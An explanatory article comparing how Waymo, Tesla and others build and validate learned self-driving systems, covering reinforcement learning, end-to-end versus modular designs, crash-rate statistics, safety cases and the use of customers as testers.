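Reinforcement learning, or learning from scored trial and error, can then improve on imitation. A program scores each step of a run, for instance adding points for progress and subtracting them for hard braking, passing too close to something or hitting it. Training adjusts the network to raise its average total score over many runs, making the choices in high-scoring runs more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely. The network can therefore learn to recover from positions that no human driver recorded.

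This only works if simulated cyclists behave like real ones. If they always give way, the network will learn to push past them. Engineers must also set the scores by hand, and deciding how many points a foot of clearance is worth brings back the problem of codifying human values that Elluswamy wanted to avoid. The problem is smaller than before, because engineers score results instead of specifying every action, and they can keep the human recordings as a guide.

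Waymo thinks its hybrid design has an advantage here. According to notes on a talk by its co-chief executive, in the forum thread *Waymo’s co-ceo presents on AI driving*, structured outputs in the middle of the system let engineers do some training and testing on compact descriptions of a scene, so they need to run the whole system, from sensors to decisions, for only part of the work. A simulator that handles a list of moving objects needs much less computing power than one that must produce convincing camera images ten times a second.

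### Waymo's own end-to-end model

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift across the field from rule-based pipelines to large driving models. Waymo has been part of that shift, and in 2024 it published EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini. EMMA takes raw camera data and directly outputs a path for the car, the objects around it and the road layout. Understanding AI reports that such models handled complicated scenes much better than a traditional modular system.

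Waymo didn't put EMMA in its taxis. The model took a lot of computing power to run and was poor at judging where things are. Models of this type can also overlook objects or invent them. They produce an answer piece by piece, as a chatbot does, and this can be slow and take an unpredictable amount of time. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels 18 feet during a half-second delay. Dolgov says a single model of this kind makes it "very easy to get started" but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

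The commercial system therefore pairs its Gemini-based network with the faster network that locates objects. Waymo's engineers probably no longer choose what the fast network records about each object. Understanding AI infers from an earlier Waymo paper that the network learns its own description of each object, a list of numbers that might include the position of a pedestrian's head and arms. If so, the planner can receive information about the cyclist's glance even though no engineer created a field for it, and one of the best arguments against modules doesn't apply to Waymo's modules.

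Waymo still presents the difference as fundamental. Thirumalai told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, "still hallucinate", and that a car has no refresh button. He published ten lessons from the company's first 200 million driverless miles to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut. Waymo's opinion deserves attention because it has tried pure end-to-end systems and has more driverless experience than its American rivals. But it has also spent more than 15 years on the slower approach and would lose the most if a faster one worked, and Thirumalai gave Axios no figures for how far the pure systems fell below Waymo's standard. Waymo's cars also have trouble with rare events. Templeton counted their performance in a San Francisco power failure in December 2025 among the company's embarrassing mistakes, and he thinks scaling takes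 so long partly because companies need to make such mistakes and learn from them.

Wayve's system may be less purely end-to-end than its marketing suggests. Its published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and the company has described an "Emergency Reflex" that can use data from other kinds of sensor. Understanding AI found no details of how the subsystem works, but wrote that it sounded a little like Waymo's fast network. According to ByteByteGo, the remaining difference between Tesla and Waymo is how much their engineers fix in advance.

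Mobileye objects that a single network can't be relied on to handle rare events safely enough, and favours a "compound AI system" that combines several learned and engineered parts. The usual reply is the "Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which use more computing power and data have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human expertise. A contributor to the forum thread *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* cites chess, Go and speech recognition as examples, and expects compound systems to be overtaken too. The thread also quotes Kyle Vogt, who founded Tesla's former rival Cruise, calling end-to-end learning "the right technical bet".

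The record of general methods is impressive, and it is the best reason to expect that hand-built parts will keep shrinking. But driving lacks the exact rules, perfect simulator and undisputed score of chess and Go, where a program can also lose a million games without harming anyone. The lesson is also a poor argument against Waymo, whose main parts are all learned. If the fast network stops helping, Waymo can remove it and have a design very like its rivals', while a company that starts with one network may have to add the missing part later. Templeton made the same argument for starting with lidar, though he is not known to have extended it to software.

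## How to show that a learned driver is safe

In his essay on cameras and lasers, Templeton wrote that when deep learning (the training of large neural networks) works, "we don't strictly know why it works, just that it does". He added that a team can correct a network's mistakes with more training without being sure why the extra training worked.

After retraining, a car that used to pass too close to cyclists beside double-parked vans may respond to a cyclist who is about to swing out. Or it may slow down only for white vans with their hazard lights on, and still pass too close when the obstacle is a skip. Templeton accepts that human brains are also somewhat opaque, but a person can at least say why they acted.

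Templeton thinks the difficulty of explaining a network's decisions could hurt or help a company in court. If the car hits a cyclist, the company can't explain how the network reached its decision, which may count against it. But the company can also say that it followed best practice and had a good safety record, and that nobody can point to a specific negligent mistake. Hand-written code gives an injured person's lawyer more evidence, such as a line that set the clearance for bicycles at two feet. With a network, the lawyer would probably look instead at people's decisions, including which sensors to leave out. Templeton thought a company might be willing to tell a court that it had chosen a lesser system to save $100,000, but not to save $3,000. The company would also need to do a lot of driving to establish the good safety record its defence relies on.

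### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car crashes at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles with no crash, we can be 95% confident that *r* is below about 3/*n*.

Templeton's argument about 200 perfect drives, in the Forbes article excerpted in *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*, looks even stronger in these terms. Two hundred drives come to about 1,500 miles, and driving that far without a crash rules out only crash rates worse than one every 500 miles. By his figures, people have a minor crash about every 150,000 miles and a police-reported crash about every 500,000. To show that a car is no worse, a company would need 450,000 miles without a minor crash, or 1.5 million without a police-reported one. Showing that it meets Musk's goal of being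 twice as good as people would take twice as many miles in each case. A single police-reported crash along the way would raise the 1.5 million to about 2.4 million.

The 1% in Templeton's argument refers to the amount of evidence, and the car may be much better than the evidence can show. Templeton thinks outsiders can hardly tell a car that is ready to drive without a supervisor tomorrow from one that is 0.1% of the way there. Tesla can, because it has the data, and he asks why a company that often makes bold predictions doesn't publish it. Tesla may have commercial reasons, so the lack of published data is only weak evidence that the numbers are bad.

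Tesla said on its second-quarter earnings call in 2026 that its 380,000 unsupervised miles had included "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By Templeton's benchmarks, an average human driver would cover that distance without a police-reported crash about 47% of the time, and without even a minor crash about 8% of the time.

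City streets produce more crashes than the national average, so the benchmark matters. Live in the Future used urban rates of 4.85 police-reported crashes and 2.78 injury crashes per million miles. At those rates, an average driver would have about a 35% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash, and about a 16% chance of driving that far without a police-reported one. Tesla's claim looks a little more impressive against these rates, but luck could still easily explain it.

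It also isn't clear what Tesla was counting, because Ashok Elluswamy, who made the claim, didn't define "notable". Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that any reports were of other vehicles hitting stationary Teslas. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, federal crash reports show about three driverless crashes a month from May to July. The 8% figure assumes no minor crashes of any kind, so it doesn't apply.

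### Tesla's crashes

In October 2025, when Tesla's Austin robotaxis still had an employee on board, Templeton counted three crashes that were probably Tesla's fault, one of them with an injury. The cars had driven about 200,000 miles by the third crash and 250,000 by the time he wrote. He compared this with an analysis suggesting that Waymo's cars, which had no supervisor on board, had caused one crash per 2.3 million miles the year before. He called Tesla's record poor for an unsupervised system and "off-the-charts poor" for a supervised one. He told a reader that a car with a safety driver should have no crashes at all, even if its software is terrible.

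Three crashes in 250,000 miles is a small sample, consistent with any true rate between about one per 28,000 miles and one per 400,000. But even the lowest of those rates is nearly six times Waymo's, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Uncertainty about who was at fault is a bigger worry. Templeton had to infer fault from reports that Tesla had heavily redacted, and he corrected his article after first including a crash that wasn't Tesla's fault. Federal rules let a company withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information (Fortune, 2026). The two companies also drove on different streets, and Tesla was still testing while Waymo ran a mature service.

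Crash counts also differ when they include every crash, regardless of fault. *More On Robotaxis* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes a count of nine Tesla crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, and notes that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported three of them.

Tesla's driverless fleet has grown quickly since the company claimed 380,000 miles. Motorhead puts the fleet's total at nearly 2 million miles and 24 crashes by the end of September 2026. On these figures, the cars crashed about once every 40,000 to 50,000 miles up to the end of July, and about once every 100,000 miles after that. Motorhead concludes that the robotaxis are getting less safe, because crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster than crashes.

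Many of the reports describe very minor incidents. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists a collision with an SUV at 0.4 miles an hour and a car that another driver hit from behind. Four of those eight Cybercabs had human supervisors. Robotaxi companies must report contacts that most people would never report to the police, so comparing the 24 crashes with Templeton's human benchmarks is misleading.

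Comparing injuries is fairer, and it favours Tesla. Motorhead mentions one driverless injury crash, but there may have been two. Loynds describes an injury in Austin at 5 miles an hour, and The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a crash involving a pothole in Dallas, after which a passenger reported seeking medical care. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or six or seven in 2 million. A driver at that rate would have two or fewer only about 4% of the time. This is evidence that driverless Teslas have fewer injury crashes than average drivers, but Tesla chooses which streets they use, and its staff may be helping them.

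That help is hard to measure. The Drive (2026) reported that when Tesla first sent out robotaxis with no monitor on board, in January 2026, staff followed them in separate cars. Templeton included these chase cars among Tesla's "tricks to mislead", since a person in a chase car can still supervise the robotaxi. Tesla also does not disclose how often remote staff intervene or how many cars each one covers, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*.

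Tesla has since released some of the crash descriptions it had withheld. Brajeshwar, in *Tesla Robotaxis involved in two low-speed crashes while under remote teleoperator control*, summarizes two crashes in which an employee was driving the car remotely. Motorhead now counts five such crashes, three of them since January 22, 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the employee took control. The network didn't steer the car into anything in those four, but a person did have to take over. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a person driving the car remotely during the crash.

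### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that over its 271 million driverless miles, it had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average drivers would have had over the same distance in its cities, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, whoever was at fault. It had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo focuses on injuries because it estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour.

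The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, did its own comparison. Its researchers read the descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was only 35% lower, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

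| Cars | Employee on board? | Crashes counted | Miles per crash | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, to September 2025 | Yes | Probably Tesla's fault | 67,000 to 83,000 | Templeton |
| Tesla, July to November 2025 | Yes | All reported | 55,000 | *More On Robotaxis* |
| Tesla, to September 2026 | No | All reported | About 80,000 | Motorhead |
| Waymo, about 2024 | No | Waymo's fault | 2.3 million | Templeton |
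| Waymo, IIHS study | No | Serious enough to tell the police | 780,000 | IIHS |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | No | Any injury, whoever was at fault | 1.5 million | Waymo |

Some researchers still aren't convinced. *More On Robotaxis* quotes Henry Liu, a professor who studies self-driving cars, as saying that Waymo controls what it releases and that its cars have mostly driven on slower city streets. Waymo partly accounts for the slower streets by leaving freeways out of the human benchmark and adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passengers, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. That is a good objection to the overall injury figure, but it doesn't explain why Waymo's cars injured 93% fewer pedestrians.

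Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. After 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes and were not directly responsible for either. Human drivers average about one death every 80 million miles, so they would have a nearly 50% chance of two or more deaths over the same distance. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles.

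The comparison also depends on which human drivers we choose. The same post argues that robotaxis will replace professional drivers, so they should have to beat taxi drivers, and it cites an old New York study that found taxi drivers' crash rates were a third lower than other drivers'. Waymo's reduction in injuries is large enough to meet this higher standard, but Tesla's record is too short to show whether its cars do.

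### What mileage can't show

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. A mileage record describes the versions that drove those miles, and every retraining changes the network. Retraining usually improves driving, but it can make the car drive worse in some situation nobody thought to check.

A large company with 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would cover 1.5 million miles in about a week, enough to check each new version against the benchmark for police-reported crashes. With Tesla's ten or so cars in 2025, the same check would have taken two years. Even the large fleet would need more than three years without a fatal crash to show that one version was no more deadly than human drivers. By then the company would have replaced that version many times, and its customers would have taken the risk in the meantime.

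Crash counts also miss bad driving that hasn't hurt anybody yet. A car could speed through school zones for years before it hit a child. A petition that NHTSA opened in October 2026 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petitioner supplied only three links to videos, and the agency hasn't decided whether to investigate.

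In a scenario test, engineers could set up a school zone on a track or in a simulator and check in an afternoon whether the car slows down. If cyclists swing out dangerously once every 10,000 miles, a million miles of driving gives 100 examples, whereas a simulator can run 100,000 such encounters overnight and repeat them all for the next version. But simulated tests only cover scenes that somebody included, and they need realistic cyclists as much as simulated training does. Liu wants such designed experiments for Waymo's cars too, with researchers controlling the weather and the road.

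Independent checks reduce the amount of proof needed from the network. Suppose a network chooses a dangerous path once every 50,000 miles, and a separate software checker catches 99 of every 100 such paths. A dangerous path then gets through once every 5 million miles. To prove that rate directly, a company would need to drive 15 million miles without a dangerous path getting through. But it can measure the network's error rate in about a million miles and test the checker on thousands of deliberately bad paths. Combining the two rates this way only works if the network and the checker fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same camera and the sun blinds it, the checker may miss the very paths that the network gets wrong.

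A safety case organizes this evidence into a structured argument. It might start from the claim that a car is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver in central Austin, at up to 45 miles an hour, except in fog. Narrower claims would support that one, such as that the car detects cyclists at night, or that it detects a blinded camera and stops. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence and stated assumptions. When the team retrains the network, it has to work out which of the evidence still holds. Waymo says it uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and the crash record as a check afterwards. This is the right order, but a company that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing, so outsiders need to examine it.

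Federal certification doesn't show that a learned driver is safe, because the standards mostly concern the vehicle and its equipment. A car could meet all of them and still drive badly. Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets these standards, and NHTSA is auditing the process and data behind that decision.

### Readable code or measured results

Koopman's objection to learned driving goes back to *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), which he wrote with Michael Wagner. Car engineers normally tie each test to a written requirement and to the part of the design that meets it. In a learned system, the training data takes the place of the requirements, and nobody can tell from watching a million video clips what the car will do in a particular situation. Koopman and Wagner thought that repeatedly testing a car and fixing its failures wouldn't be enough to make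 it safe. They suggested pairing complicated software with a simpler monitor that engineers can check by ordinary methods.

The objection predates today's end-to-end systems, but it applies most strongly to them because they have the fewest intermediate parts to test. It also applies to the learned parts of Waymo's cars.

Defenders of learned drivers reply that results matter more than readable code. Tesla told the US Senate that it develops its cars with "a strong focus on real‑world performance". Examiners license human drivers without knowing how their brains make decisions. Readable code can be dangerous too, and in practice no engineer could predict how Tesla's old 300,000 lines of code would behave at every junction. If a car hurts far fewer people than human drivers do, refusing to use it because nobody can explain its decisions would lead to more deaths.

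That reply is convincing once the results exist. Waymo relies heavily on networks that nobody fully understands, and its injury record is still very good. But before there are any driverless miles to count, somebody has to decide whether to remove the driver. The comparison with a driving test is weaker than it looks, because examiners already know a lot about people, such as that someone who recognizes a child in sunshine will also recognize one in rain. A network might not, and then every car running that version would have the same fault.

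### Customers as testers

In 2022, Dan O'Dowd, a critic of Tesla, released a video of a Tesla, allegedly running FSD, hitting a child-sized dummy. Some Tesla fans responded by trying the test with their own children. Templeton thought the argument missed the point, since "of course a prototype fails in ways like this". He wanted to know whether people were getting hurt, how developers can test these cars, and whether it is acceptable for customers to take part.

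His summary of the article leaves the last question open. He has elsewhere praised Tesla's customers as a way to find rare situations, and by asking first about injuries he seems inclined to judge the practice by its results, though that isn't blanket approval. Customers who bought the software may be tired or looking at a phone, whereas a company's safety drivers are trained and paid to watch the road. Cyclists and other road users haven't agreed to take part.

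People are getting hurt in these cars, though that doesn't show the software is to blame. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, was reportedly on. The federal records are redacted, so the public can't tell what part the software played. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026 among Teslas using driver assistance, well over twice as many as a year earlier, and says crashes grew faster than miles driven. Some of that growth probably reflects where people use FSD, since city driving rose from 36% to 42% of its miles in about a year. Answering Templeton's question properly would require comparing the same customers on the same kinds of street with FSD on and off, and Tesla is best placed to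 do that.
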